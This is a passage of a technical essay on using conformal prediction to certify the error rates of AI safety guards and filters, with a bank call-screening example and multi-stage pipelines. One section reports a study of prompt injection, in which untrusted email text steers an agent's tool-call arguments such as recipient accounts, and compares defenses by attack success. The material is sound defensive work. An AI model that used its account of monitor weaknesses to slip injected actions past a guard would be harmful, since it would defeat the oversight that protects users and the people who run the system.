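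The new call's score can be ranked with the 99 old ones, from smallest to largest. Under exchangeability, and assuming no ties, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. If its rank is 90 or lower, at most 89 old scores are smaller, so it falls below the 90th smallest old score and the set contains the true amount. If its rank is 91 or higher, at least 90 old scores are smaller and the set misses it. The chance that the set contains the true amount, called its conformal coverage, is therefore exactly 90%.

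For other numbers of cases, rounding can raise the coverage above 1 − α, by at most 1/(n + 1) if there are no ties. Ties can only raise it further.

This argument does not depend on how good the recognizer is. A recognizer that outputs random numbers has the same 90% guarantee, but its sets are too large to be useful. Angelopoulos and Bates stress that the usefulness of the sets depends mainly on the score, so a bank with a poor recognizer gets a valid guarantee but a guard that almost always abstains.

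### Letting the guard act on a set

A guard can act on a prediction set by checking every member against its rule. If all members lead to the same verdict, it gives that verdict; otherwise, it abstains.

| Prediction set | Verdicts under the 500-dollar limit | What the guard does |
|---|---|---|
| {100, 110} | Both within the limit | Allows the transfer |
| {100, 1000} | One within, one above | Abstains |
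| {2000, 3000} | Both above the limit | Stops the transfer |
| Empty | None | Abstains |

If the set contains the true amount and all its members lead to the same verdict, that verdict is right, even if it remains unclear whether the caller said 100 or 110. An automatic verdict can therefore be wrong only if the set misses the true amount, which happens in at most 10% of calls. This assumes that the guard applies its rule without error, as it can when comparing a number to a limit. A guard that has to interpret a sentence adds errors of its own, and the bank then needs a guarantee that covers both stages.

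The 10% is a share of all calls, including those on which the guard abstains. If the guard decides half the calls and abstains on the rest, up to 20% of its verdicts could be wrong. The errors could also fall on the calls that matter most. If 5% of callers ask for more than 500 dollars, the guard could wrongly allow every one of those transfers and still stay within the 10%.

Class-conditional conformal prediction addresses this by using a separate threshold for each kind of true answer. The bank would collect calibration calls in which the caller really asked for more than 500 dollars, and use the threshold from those calls to decide whether an amount above 500 belongs in a set. At least 90% of the sets for such calls contain the true amount, so the guard wrongly allows at most 10% of the large transfers. The bank has to find enough large transfers to calibrate on, which takes longer than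 collecting ordinary calls.

### Guarantees on average and for one calibration sample

Prediction sets count every miss equally, but a bank may care how much money it loses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to any loss with an upper limit B, provided that a more cautious setting never increases the loss on any case. The method picks the least cautious setting λ for which

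(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration case i. The extra B treats the new case as if it will incur the largest possible loss.

Suppose the bank has 99 recordings of fraudulent requests and defines the loss as the fraction of the money it can't recover. To keep the expected loss on the next fraudulent request to at most 5%, the losses on the 99 recordings can add up to no more than 4, since (4 + 1)/100 = 5%. For example, the bank could lose all the money on four requests, or half the money on eight.

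Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on images of gut polyps, where the loss was the fraction of a polyp's pixels that the model failed to mark. With 1,000 calibration images and a 10% limit, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%. But the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many splits exceeded the limit.

This doesn't break the guarantee, because the guarantees of conformal risk control and split conformal prediction both hold on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that this average is over the draw of the calibration data as well as the new case. A bank calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for thousands of calls, so an unlucky calibration sample affects all of them.

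When cases are independent and there are no ties, the distribution of a split conformal threshold's true coverage is known exactly. With 99 calibration cases and a 10% target error rate, it is Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration samples give a true coverage below 90%, and about 6% give one below 85%. With 1,000 calibration cases, coverage is usually between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 for most purposes.

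*Learn then Test*, by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), gives a guarantee for the setting chosen with the bank's own calibration sample. The designer chooses an error limit α and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration sample, that setting's true error rate is at most α.

The method treats each possible setting as a hypothesis to test. Suppose the bank has 300 checked calls and wants at most 10% of the guard's automatic verdicts to be wrong, with δ at 5%. Before looking at the results, the bank lists its confidence thresholds from strictest to loosest. It then takes each threshold in order, calculates the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were 10%, and stops at the first threshold where that chance is above 5%.

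| Minimum confidence | Calls decided | Wrong verdicts | Observed error rate | Chance of so few errors at a true rate of 10% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 1.4% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 120 | 5 | 4.2% | 1.6% | Pass |
| 0.80 | 200 | 14 | 7.0% | 9.3% | Fail |
| 0.70 | 260 | 20 | 7.7% | | Not tested |

The bank sets the threshold at 0.90. The observed error rate at 0.80 was only 7%, but 200 calls are too few to rule out a true rate above 10%.

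The bank can test several thresholds without raising its chance of certifying a bad one above 5%. It can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one on its list passes by luck, and the chance of that is at most 5%. This holds only if the bank fixes the order in advance. If it looked through the results and picked its favorite threshold, it would need a stricter test.

*Learn then Test* can also control the error rate among the cases the guard decides, which ordinary conformal risk control can't. That rate can rise when the guard becomes more cautious. If a guard makes one error in ten verdicts and then abstains on five of the correct ones, its error rate doubles to one in five. With losses like this, the expected loss under conformal risk control can be arbitrarily close to the maximum.

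| Method | What it limits | Over the draw of the calibration sample |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | The chance that the set misses the true answer | On average |
| Conformal risk control | The expected loss, if more caution never increases it | On average |
| Learn then Test | Any error rate that the designer can test, including errors among decided cases | With probability at least 1 − δ |

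*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the second method to losses that can rise as caution increases. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a construction that improves on any valid procedure of this kind, but it still assumes exchangeability and bounds an expected loss.

### All calls, groups of calls and this call

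Learn then Test protects the bank against an unlucky calibration sample, but its error rate is still an average over future calls. It does not give the probability that the system is right about a particular call, which is what a caller would like to know.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower patients' blood pressure. The predictions can be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of the patients under 25, if they are right for enough of the older patients. At the bank, noisy calls are 20% of the traffic. A guarantee of 10% error over all calls allows 50% error on noisy calls if there are no errors on clear ones.

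The strongest promise would hold for every individual input x:

P(the set contains the true answer | X = x) ≥ 1 − α.

Barber and colleagues restate a result by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman showing that this guarantee is useless without assumptions about the data. If a method meets the guarantee for every possible distribution, its prediction intervals for a numerical answer have infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability of repeating exactly.

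To see why, suppose a method gave a small set of amounts for a recording the bank had never received before. In another possible world, callers behave the same way except on recordings nearly identical to this one, where the true amount lies outside the set. The 99 calibration calls would almost certainly look the same in both worlds, so a method that must work in both can't rule out any amount.

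A method can meet the 90% guarantee without listening to the call. It randomly returns the set of all possible answers 90% of the time and an empty set the other 10%. Each caller's set then has a 90% probability of containing the true answer. A guard that acts on these sets will abstain on every call where the possible answers lead to different verdicts.

Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, in which the error limit α must hold in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population (δ here is a group's size, not a failure probability). A simple way to meet it is to limit the overall error to αδ, because even if all the errors fall in one such group, its error rate is at most αδ/δ = α. To limit error to 5% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, this method needs overall coverage of 99.5% instead of 95%.

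Their main theorem shows that when inputs vary continuously, no method can do essentially better than this in average interval length. The difficulty is that "every group" includes groups nobody would think of, such as an arbitrary collection of unrelated recordings. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) reports that these limits still hold and describes later methods as designed to meet relaxed versions of the guarantee.

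Conformal methods can give guarantees for groups that the designer names in advance. The simplest method is to calibrate each group separately, so that the threshold for noisy calls comes from noisy calibration calls. If groups overlap, Barber and colleagues calculate a threshold for each group that contains the new case and use the largest. This works well when the groups are simple and there is enough data. If the family of groups is so rich that it can split almost any collection of 2n + 2 cases in every possible way, the method again gives the trivial solution.

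A promise for noisy calls is still an average over noisy calls, so the choice of groups runs into the reference class problem again.

Weighted methods give some calibration cases more influence than others. The bank could give more weight to calls about as noisy as the new one, or to kinds of calls it expects to become more common. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) applies weights to calibration cases for general losses. Weighting by similarity makes the average more representative of cases like the new one, but the average then effectively rests on fewer cases. If 80 clear calls have a weight of 1 and 20 noisy calls a weight of 10, a common formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about 38 cases instead of 100.

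### How much a guard must abstain

If a guard makes too many errors, it can reach its target only by abstaining, and simple algebra gives the least it can get away with. Let μ be its average loss if it decides every case, α the target for decided cases, M the largest possible loss on one case and φ the decided share. Decided cases contribute at most αφ to the average loss, and the others would have contributed at most M(1 − φ). So

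μ ≤ αφ + M(1 − φ),

which rearranges to

1 − φ ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α).

With a base error of 20%, a target of 10% and a maximum loss of 1, the guard must abstain on at least 0.10/0.90, or about 11%, of cases. For example, if a guard makes 180 errors in 900 cases, abstaining on 100 of the cases it gets wrong leaves 80 errors in 800 cases, or 10%.

This works only if the guard would have got all 100 abstained cases wrong. A real confidence signal also flags cases the guard would have got right. If only half the abstentions are errors, the guard has to abstain on (0.20 − 0.10)/(0.50 − 0.10) = 25% of cases. If the signal is no better than chance, 20% of the decided cases will be wrong however many the guard abstains on, so it can't reach the target without abstaining on every case.

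Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, recommends calculating this floor before calibrating. Kotte tested six open language models on eight datasets, with tasks that included finding names in text, answering trivia questions and filling in structured records. On one news dataset, the smallest model had an average loss of 42% and would have to abstain on at least 35.6% of inputs to reach a 10% target. The largest had a loss of 24% and a floor of 15.6%. On a set of real search questions, the average loss was 80% and the floor was 78.2%.

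Kotte then tried to certify 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, with targets of 20% or lower. The simplest statistical bound certified 51 combinations, and the best bound certified 80 (11%). None of the certified combinations exceeded its target on the test data. Despite the paper's title, the certificates are Learn-then-Test guarantees, with a 10% probability of failure over the calibration sample.

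The structured records were easy to certify because the models' average loss on them was only about 3%. The tasks with the most errors, where a guarantee would be most valuable, were the hardest to certify. More calibration data can't lower a model's average loss, so the designer has to improve the model or accept a higher target loss.

### How many checked cases a certificate takes

The bank needs enough checked cases to certify a guard, even one with a low error rate. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that at least 90% of the guard's verdicts are right. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases would be 0.9ⁿ. This first drops below 5% at n = 29, where it is 4.7%, so 29 checked verdicts with no errors are enough. With one error the bank needs 46 cases, and with two it needs 61.

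Planning on 29 cases would be a mistake, because even a good guard will probably make at least one error in that many. A guard with a true error rate of 5% has a 0.95²⁹, or about 23%, chance of making none. Priye and colleagues therefore calculate that 179 cases are needed for an 80% chance of getting the certificate. With 179 cases, a guard can make up to 11 errors and still pass, and one with a 5% error rate makes about nine on average.

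To certify several groups at once, the method divides the 5% failure probability among them. With fifty groups, each certificate can have only a 0.1% chance of failing, so each requires stronger evidence.

| Groups | True error rate | Checked cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

The number of checked cases needed per group grows slowly with the number of groups, but it rises sharply as the true error rate approaches the 10% limit. At 9%, fifty groups need about 670,000 checked cases in total. Making the guard slightly more accurate, or setting its threshold slightly higher, can therefore save far more labeling than merging groups.

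These numbers include only cases the guard decides. If it decides 40% of calls, the bank has to check about 450 calls to get 179 verdicts. Certifying the miss rate is harder still because only harmful calls count toward it. To show with 95% confidence that a guard misses at most 1% of harmful calls, the bank needs 299 of them with no misses. If one call in a hundred is harmful, the bank would need a random sample of about 29,900 calls to get that many.

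Priye and colleagues also measured how much traffic real gates could decide under a certificate of 90% accuracy. A comment moderation model that was right 89% of the time could decide 97% of comments on average. A language model that was right on 83% of its tool calls (requests to run an outside program) could decide only 17% of them. The abstention floors for these error rates are about 1% and 8%. The moderation gate abstained on an average of 3% of comments, close to its floor, while the tool-call gate abstained on 83% of calls, far above its floor.

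Certifying each of four categories of tool call separately reduced the decided share to 9%. In simulations, giving more of the failure probability to groups that were close to passing raised the decided share by 3.8 percentage points when the true error rates were known, and by 1.1 points when the planner had to estimate them from one noisy sample.

### Separate limits for each part of a tool call

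The right groups may be parts of a single action. When an AI agent pays an invoice, the tool call has several arguments, such as the account, the amount and a message. Text from an untrusted email may reasonably influence the message but should never determine the account. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gave each argument a role, such as "target" for recipients and accounts, "credential" for passwords and keys, or "content" for message text, and set a separate error limit for each role.

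A single error limit for all arguments can hide failures in a rare role. In the study's data, targets made up about 12% of arguments, so a 1% limit over all arguments could permit errors in about 8% of targets if every error fell on a target. With GPT-4o as the agent and an overall limit of 10%, attackers controlled 10.5% of the targets the agent produced. With separate limits, they controlled none. The 10.5% figure comes from one split of the data, and another analysis, averaged over 20 splits, gives 5.0%. On a second benchmark, a single 10% limit kept overall errors to 2.9% but let through every attacked target.

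The method applies conformal risk control separately to each role. It scores each argument by how much more closely it resembles the untrusted text than the user's request, and allows the argument if the score is below the role's threshold. With n calibration arguments, a role's error limit can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), because the formula adds one imaginary error. Each model had 145 to 531 targets, enough for a 1% limit.

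Credentials were too rare to certify separately, with at most 22 per split and none in some splits of one model. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled them with targets and commands and certified the pool at 1%. The error rate for credentials alone could still be above 1%. They estimate that a separate 1% certificate with 95% confidence would require about 300 credentials, but all six models together produced only about 91.

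Separate limits stopped more attacks but also got in the way of more legitimate work.

| Defense | Attacks that changed a high-risk argument | Harmless arguments blocked or changed | Tasks completed if flagged calls are rejected | Tasks completed if trusted values are restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0% | 35.1% | 35.1% |
| One conformal limit for the whole call | 6.0% | 16.4% | 27.4% | 35.0% |
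| Fixed threshold on each argument | 2.1% | 6.6% | 27.2% | 32.3% |
| Separate conformal limit for each role | 0.0% | 30.6% | 9.9% | 25.2% |

Compared with the fixed threshold, separate limits removed the last 2.1% of successful attacks but cut completed tasks by almost two thirds when the system rejected flagged calls. Restoring the trusted value instead, such as the account number the user gave, avoided much of that loss. The researchers replayed recorded runs, so the agents could not try another approach after a block, and the actual loss could be smaller.

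Most of the protection seems to come from treating roles separately. On new attacks and models, without recalibration, fixed thresholds for each role stayed within the limit as reliably as conformal ones. Recalibrating on the new conditions gave the conformal thresholds a modest advantage, with 97.5% of conditions within the limit against 89.4%.

The certificate also assumes that arguments with the same role are independent, which may fail when one run produces several of them. In that case, the suggested fix is to count each run once.

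A more serious problem for live use is that the error rate includes arguments that nobody attacked. In the tests, attackers attempted to compromise 85% to 94% of targets, so a low error rate meant few attacks succeeded. If they attacked only 1% of targets, a guard that let every attack through would still meet a 1% limit. Calibrating only on attacked arguments avoids this, because the limit then applies to the share of attacks that succeed, however rare attacks are.

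## Carrying a guarantee across several stages

A safety filter often depends on several models in a row, and guaranteeing each model's reliability separately does not guarantee the same reliability for the whole chain. Suppose a Spanish-speaking customer calls a bank. A recognizer transcribes the call, a translator turns the transcript into English, and a guard judges the translation. The bank calibrates each model to be right on 90% of calls. Joint coverage is the share of calls on which all three models are right, and it depends on how often their errors fall on the same calls.

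| Where the errors fall in 100 calls | Calls with at least one error | Joint coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All three models err on the same ten calls | 10 | 90% |
| The errors are independent | 27.1 | 72.9% |
| No two models err on the same call | 30 | 70% |

The bank can count on only 70% unless it knows how the errors overlap. When guards check the same action in parallel, one can catch what another misses, but in this chain a single error can make the verdict wrong.

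### The union bound and its cost

The simplest remedy is to give each stage a share of the error budget. The union bound states that the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances:

P(at least one stage fails) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_K.

To keep the total error at 10% over three stages, the bank can allow each stage 3.33%. This works no matter how the errors are related. Statisticians call the equal split the Bonferroni correction.

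The stricter limits make the prediction sets larger and require more calibration data. A 3.33% limit takes at least 29 calibration cases, while a 10% limit takes only 9. If the errors are independent, joint coverage is 90.3%, so little of the extra set size and data is wasted. If all the errors fall on the same calls, joint coverage is 96.7%, and the sets are larger than they had to be.

Real errors often overlap. In *Max-Rank*, Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2023) tested models that predict several numbers at once, aiming for all of them to fall inside their intervals 90% of the time. The numbers don't form a chain, but the arithmetic is the same.

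| Data | Numbers predicted | If errors were independent | Separate calibration | Union bound | Max-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website traffic | 3 | 73% | 83% | 95% | 91% |
| River flow | 8 | 43% | 50% | 92% | 90% |
| Product prices | 16 | 19% | 50% | 96% | 90% |

Max-rank replaces the union bound. It ranks each calibration case's score separately at every stage and keeps the case's worst rank. With 99 cases and a 10% limit, it takes the 90th smallest of these worst ranks and sets each stage's threshold to that stage's score at that rank. For three stages, the resulting rank is 90 if they all rank the cases in the same order, the same as for a single stage, and about 97 if their errors are independent.

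Max-rank's intervals were 15% to 31% narrower than the union bound's. Max-rank has no advantage when one stage tends to succeed where another fails, and it needs roughly 100 calibration cases per stage when the stages' errors are independent.

### Passing a set through the guard

If the recognizer returns a set of possible amounts, the guard can choose the action whose worst result over the whole set is least bad. For example, suppose the set is {100, 1000} and the bank's costs are the same as before. For simplicity, assume that every request for 1000 dollars is fraudulent and every request for 100 dollars is honest.

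| Action | Cost if the caller said 100 | Cost if the caller said 1000 | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Block | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Review | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The guard should send the call to staff, or block it if there are no reviewers. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, proved that this rule is the best worst-case choice for someone who knows only the sets' coverage and wants a guaranteed minimum result with high probability. According to *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026), such a person loses nothing by using a set instead of full probabilities, provided the set was designed for the decision.

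An ordinary conformal set may not suit the bank's costs. In the earlier example, the threshold excluded amounts with a probability below 0.15. If "transfer 1000" had a probability of 0.14, the set would be {100} and the guard would allow the transfer. But if that probability is calibrated, a 14% chance of losing 100 costs 14 on average, while a review costs 1. An error limit of 10% is too loose when a miss costs a hundred times as much as a review.

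Robots can use sets in the same way. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) studies an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a camera. A neural network turns each image into a set of possible positions, and a filter permits a move only if it would be safe from every position in the set. If only a left turn is safe from one position and only a right turn is safe from another, the filter permits no move. The researchers suggest ending automatic control at that point, which is a form of abstention.

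The paper's guarantee applies to each move, and risks can add up over a long run. Even for an aircraft that always knows its position and never gets stuck, the paper's bound on the chance of reaching an unsafe state in n moves is 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, where λ is the risk the filter permits per move. With λ at 1%, the bound after 100 moves is 63%. The coverage of the position sets also depends on how well the calibration images match the places the aircraft visits, and the filter affects where the aircraft goes.

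A guard that makes its own mistakes can return a set of verdicts for each reading it receives. *TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to question answering. A retriever selects a set of passages, a language model produces a set of answers from each passage, and the system combines all the answers. If the passage set misses the relevant passage at most 5% of the time, and the answer set for the relevant passage misses the right answer at most 5% of the time, the combined set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. The bank would calibrate the guard on correct transcripts and then run it on every transcript in the recognizer's set.

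The sets can grow quickly as the coverage target rises. With GPT-3.5 on biomedical questions, they held an average of 2.5 different answers at a 50% target, 4.4 at 80% and 8.9 at 90%. Searching for the best division of the error budget between the two stages made the sets about 16% smaller at the higher targets. The combined sets usually exceeded their coverage target, because the language model sometimes produced a right answer without the relevant passage. But Li and colleagues tested only questions for which the retriever could find the relevant passage and the model could produce a right answer. Excluding cases in which a stage cannot succeed would be risky at the bank, because a recognizer may never list the right amount for some noisy calls.

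Each added stage multiplies the number of possibilities. Three transcripts with three translations each give the guard nine texts to judge, and five such stages give 243. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) avoids similar growth inside computer programs by summarizing each set as a single abstract value. The bank could summarize a set of amounts as a range, such as 100 to 400 dollars, and check only its upper end.

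When a guard has only two possible verdicts, the growth appears as extra abstentions. If each text independently had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless call with one text would cause doubt 5% of the time, and a harmless call with nine texts would cause doubt 37% of the time.

More caution early in the chain can also increase losses later, in which case ordinary conformal risk control doesn't apply directly. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) handles this by calibrating in sequence. It first sets how confident a detector must be to report an object, then calibrates the object's location and label, dividing the total error limit between those two.

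### PASC: one threshold for every stage

Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, replaces the separate stage thresholds with a single one:

1. Run each calibration case through the whole chain and give every stage a score from 0 to 1, where a high score means a poor fit.
2. Keep only the largest score for each case.
3. Find the conformal threshold for these largest scores. With 1,000 cases and a 10% limit, it is the 901st smallest.
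4. Use that threshold at every stage for new cases, and accept the chain's output only if no stage exceeds it.

All the scores are below the threshold exactly when the largest one is, so a guarantee for the largest score covers the whole chain. Timans and colleagues note that earlier researchers had already used the largest score in this way, and that the method requires scores on comparable scales. If the recognizer's scores never exceed 0.2 and the guard's often reach 0.9, the guard's scores determine the threshold and the recognizer's sets include almost everything. Using ranks instead of raw scores avoids this problem.

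Kotte tested PASC on a chain that finds names in news articles, links them to encyclopedia entries and assigns each one of 18 types. The target was 90%. Joint coverage was 86.5% with separate calibration, 93.4% with the union bound and 96.4% with PASC. The average set size was 1.083 for all three methods. Kotte also divided the 500 test sentences into fifths by their first-stage score.

| Method | All sentences | Easiest four fifths | Hardest fifth |
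|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calibration | 86.5% | 100% | 30% |
| Union bound | 93.4% | 100% | 67% |
| PASC | 96.4% | 100% | 82% |

The averages hide the failures in the hardest fifth of sentences, but the table is weak evidence about chains. A sentence counts as covered when its scores are below the threshold, so sorting by score puts the failures at one end. There were no failures outside that fifth, which suggests that the later stages rarely failed on their own. Kotte reports 86.0% coverage for the first stage alone and 86.5% for the whole chain, so this experiment gives little evidence that errors compound from stage to stage.

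A more basic problem is that the scores, as Kotte defines them, use the probability of the label the model predicted, when they should use the probability of the true label. Suppose the bank's recognizer writes "transfer 100" with a probability of 0.95 when the caller said 1000. The score based on the predicted amount is 0.05, which looks very good, while a score based on the true amount would be at least 0.95. If Kotte computed the results as described, a confident mistake counts as covered. The 96.4% is then the decided share, meaning the share of sentences on which the models were confident enough, and it doesn't measure how often they were right.

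In one test with a 20% error limit, PASC's coverage also fell short of the required 80%, averaging 76.6% over five splits of the data. Kotte explains that a single threshold works best at stricter limits. That could explain large sets but not low coverage, because a valid guarantee has to hold at every limit.

A more likely cause is that the test sentences were harder than the calibration sentences, which breaks exchangeability. When Kotte pooled the two groups and split them again at random, first-stage coverage with a 5% limit averaged 95.0%, as the theory predicts. With the original split it was 90.6%, more than three standard deviations lower. A version of the union bound with tuned shares also fell short, reaching 83.4% instead of 90%.

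If both problems are real, the experiment doesn't show that PASC controls errors, or even that it reliably controls how often the chain accepts its own output. The 96.4% coverage isn't reassuring either, because Kotte's theorem limits coverage to about 90.1% when no scores are tied. PASC had exactly the same coverage with a 5% limit, so many scores were probably tied. The argument about the largest score is still correct. The bank could use it with scores based on the true answers, and then count how many accepted verdicts were wrong.

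### Splitting the error between two stages

When the final output is a number, we can measure how much of its error comes from upstream. Suppose the guard predicts how much money the bank will lose on a call, and the actual loss is 400 dollars. From a human transcript, the guard predicts 340 dollars, an error of 60. From the speech recognizer's transcript, it predicts 200 dollars, an error of 200. The guard accounts for 60 dollars of that error and the recognizer for the other 140.

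Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling*, define these parts as

R₂ = |y − μ₂(x)| and ΔR₁ = | |y − μ₂(x)| − |y − μ₂(x̂)| |,

where y is the true final value, x the true intermediate value, x̂ the upstream model's version of it, and μ₂ the downstream model. The total error is never more than R₂ + ΔR₁. If the bank finds a limit that ΔR₁ exceeds in at most a share c of cases, and another that R₂ exceeds in at most a share d, the interval that extends from the prediction by the sum of the two limits in each direction has a coverage of at least 1 − c − d.

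This is the union bound again, and the interval is often wider than necessary because both parts are rarely large at once. Zhang and colleagues therefore give each limit a weight between 0 and 1:

1. Train both models on one set of data.
2. Measure the two parts of the error on a second set and find a limit for each.
3. List pairs of weights. On a third set, count how often the true value falls outside the interval that each pair produces.
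4. Keep the pairs that pass a statistical test of the error rate, with a correction for testing many pairs, as in Learn then Test.
5. Use one of these pairs for new cases. If none passes, give no interval.

When no pair passes, the researchers take this as a sign that conditions have changed and the models may need retraining. It can also mean that there are too few cases for any pair to pass, even one that makes no errors.

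The test can be so strict that the intervals become very wide, so Zhang and colleagues also allow a tolerance. A tolerance of five percentage points made the intervals much narrower in simulations with stable conditions, but it lowers the guarantee for a nominal 90% target to 85%.

The split can also understate the effect of upstream errors. Suppose the correct value is 400 dollars, and the guard predicts 340 from the human transcript and 460 from the machine transcript. Both predictions are off by 60 dollars, so ΔR₁ is zero. The method attributes none of the error to the recognizer, even though the recognizer changed the prediction by 120 dollars.

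The method needs the true intermediate value for each held-out case. In one example from the research, an upstream model forecasts car industry figures and a second model uses them to predict used car prices. The true figures arrive a few months later at no extra cost. For a voice system, someone has to transcribe the calls. A guard that reads forecasts of an agent's actions falls between these cases, because an action's real consequences appear only if the guard allows it.

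### Adding up accepted errors

A guard can also pass its doubtful cases to a stronger guard, which can pass its own doubtful cases to an even stronger one. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called CompCRC for such cascades. A cascade stops as soon as one stage accepts its own answer, so the accepted errors can be added across stages without counting any query's error twice.

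They have to be counted as a share of all queries. Suppose 100 queries enter a cascade with three stages.

| Stage | Answers accepted | Errors among them | Error rate among accepted answers | Share of all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 7 | 10% | 7% |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 2% |
| 3 | 20 | 1 | 5% | 1% |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10% |

The second stage's 2 errors are 20% of the 10 answers it accepted, but only 2% of the 100 queries. The last column adds up to the total error rate, while the error rates among accepted answers add up to a meaningless 35%. CompCRC uses the last column and works as follows:

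1. On one set of labeled queries, try several ways of dividing the error budget, taking into account what each stage costs, how many queries reach it and how often it errs. Find suitable acceptance thresholds for each division.
2. On a second set, choose the version with the lowest cost for its accuracy, and fix its settings.
3. Run the whole cascade on a separate set of queries for each stage. If stage k accepts m wrong answers among n queries, it passes when (m + 1)/(n + 1) is within its share of the budget.
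4. Use the cascade only if every stage passes. Otherwise, switch to a fallback chosen in advance.

This keeps the expected share of accepted errors within the total budget, however the stages' errors are related. That expected share is an average that includes calibration samples on which the cascade fails its checks and never runs, which count as zero error. The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly apply to the cascades that pass. If a cascade had a 50% chance of passing, its true error rate could in principle be twice the budget.

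Sun and colleagues tested three small open models on exam questions (MMLU), math problems (GSM8K) and sentence completion (HellaSwag). Their main results use an error budget of 45%, which would be barely better than a coin toss for a guard with two verdicts. The observed share of accepted errors was lower, at 16.7% to 35.0%. The smallest budgets at which the cascade passed were 35% on MMLU, 30% on GSM8K and 40% on HellaSwag.

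The table compares its accuracy with that of a cascade certified only as a whole and with that of the middle model alone.

| Test | CompCRC | Certified as a whole | Middle model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.3% | 82.0% | 85.0% |
| GSM8K | 75.3% | 74.7% | 86.7% |
| HellaSwag | 65.0% | 63.0% | 69.3% |

CompCRC's lead over the cascade certified as a whole is two to six questions out of 300, which could easily be chance. The middle model alone was more accurate than CompCRC on all three tests and cheaper to run, so developers should check that a cascade improves on a single model before using CompCRC to certify it.

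Its checks do show which stage is over budget. With a total budget of 30% on MMLU, the first stage used about twice its share and the second used 2.6 times its share, while the third was well within its limit. A cascade can also fail a stage's limit even though its total is within budget. With a 25% budget on GSM8K, the three stages together used 18.2%, but the third used 3.12%, over its share of 3.07%. The cascade would have passed with one fewer error among 384 questions.

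Answers from the fallback count as zero error, even if they are wrong. This mattered little in the tests, where only three math problems reached the end of the cascade without an accepted answer. But in such cases the fallback returns the most confident rejected answer. A bank that handled doubtful transfers this way would leave its riskiest verdicts out of its error count. Counting fallback answers as zero error makes sense only if the fallback is very reliable, such as a careful human review.

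As with prediction sets, a limit on errors over all queries can be loose for the cases that the cascade decides. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) instead limits the error among accepted cases. It first chooses which cases to accept and then calibrates only on those, which leaves less data for calibration.

### Calibrating the whole pipeline or each stage

The bank can treat the recognizer, translator and guard as one model. It collects calls known to be harmful or harmless and uses them to calibrate the final verdict with the methods for a single decision. This certifies the final verdict, which the bank cares about most, and counts a right verdict as correct even if the guard reached it from a bad transcript.

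That credit can be large. In the earlier example without a translator, where 60% of harmful calls came from noisy lines, the recognizer corrupted 18.8% of harmful calls and the guard missed 5% of those with adequate transcripts. Adding the two rates gives an upper limit of 23.8% on the miss rate. The actual miss rate was lower, at 13.5%, because the guard still caught half the calls with corrupted transcripts.

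Certifying each stage can also take more data than certifying the whole pipeline. The bank can certify a 1% miss rate for the whole pipeline with 299 harmful calls and no misses, the same number it would need for a single guard. If it splits both the 1% limit and the 5% chance of a false certificate equally between two stages, it needs 736 harmful calls with no failure at either stage.

| Method | What it certifies | Labels needed | Does it locate the fault? | What to redo with a new upstream model |
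|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-pipeline calibration | The final verdict | The right verdict | No | Rerun and recalibrate the whole pipeline |
| Union bound | Every stage at once | The right output of each stage | Yes | The upstream stage, if the guard was calibrated on correct inputs |
| PASC, with true-label scores | Every stage at once | The right output of each stage | Partly, from the stage with the largest score | Rerun every stage and find a new threshold |
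| Two-stage decomposition | An interval for a final number | The true intermediate and final values | Yes, though opposite errors can cancel | The upstream part and the weights |
| CompCRC | Accepted errors over all queries | The right answer to each query | Yes, by budget share | Every stage, since different queries will reach the later ones |

For most filters, I would calibrate the whole pipeline to get the guarantee and use a smaller sample labeled at each stage to find faults. In the same example, the guard would miss about 135 of 1,000 harmful calls with machine transcripts and 50 with human ones, so the bank should improve the recognizer first.

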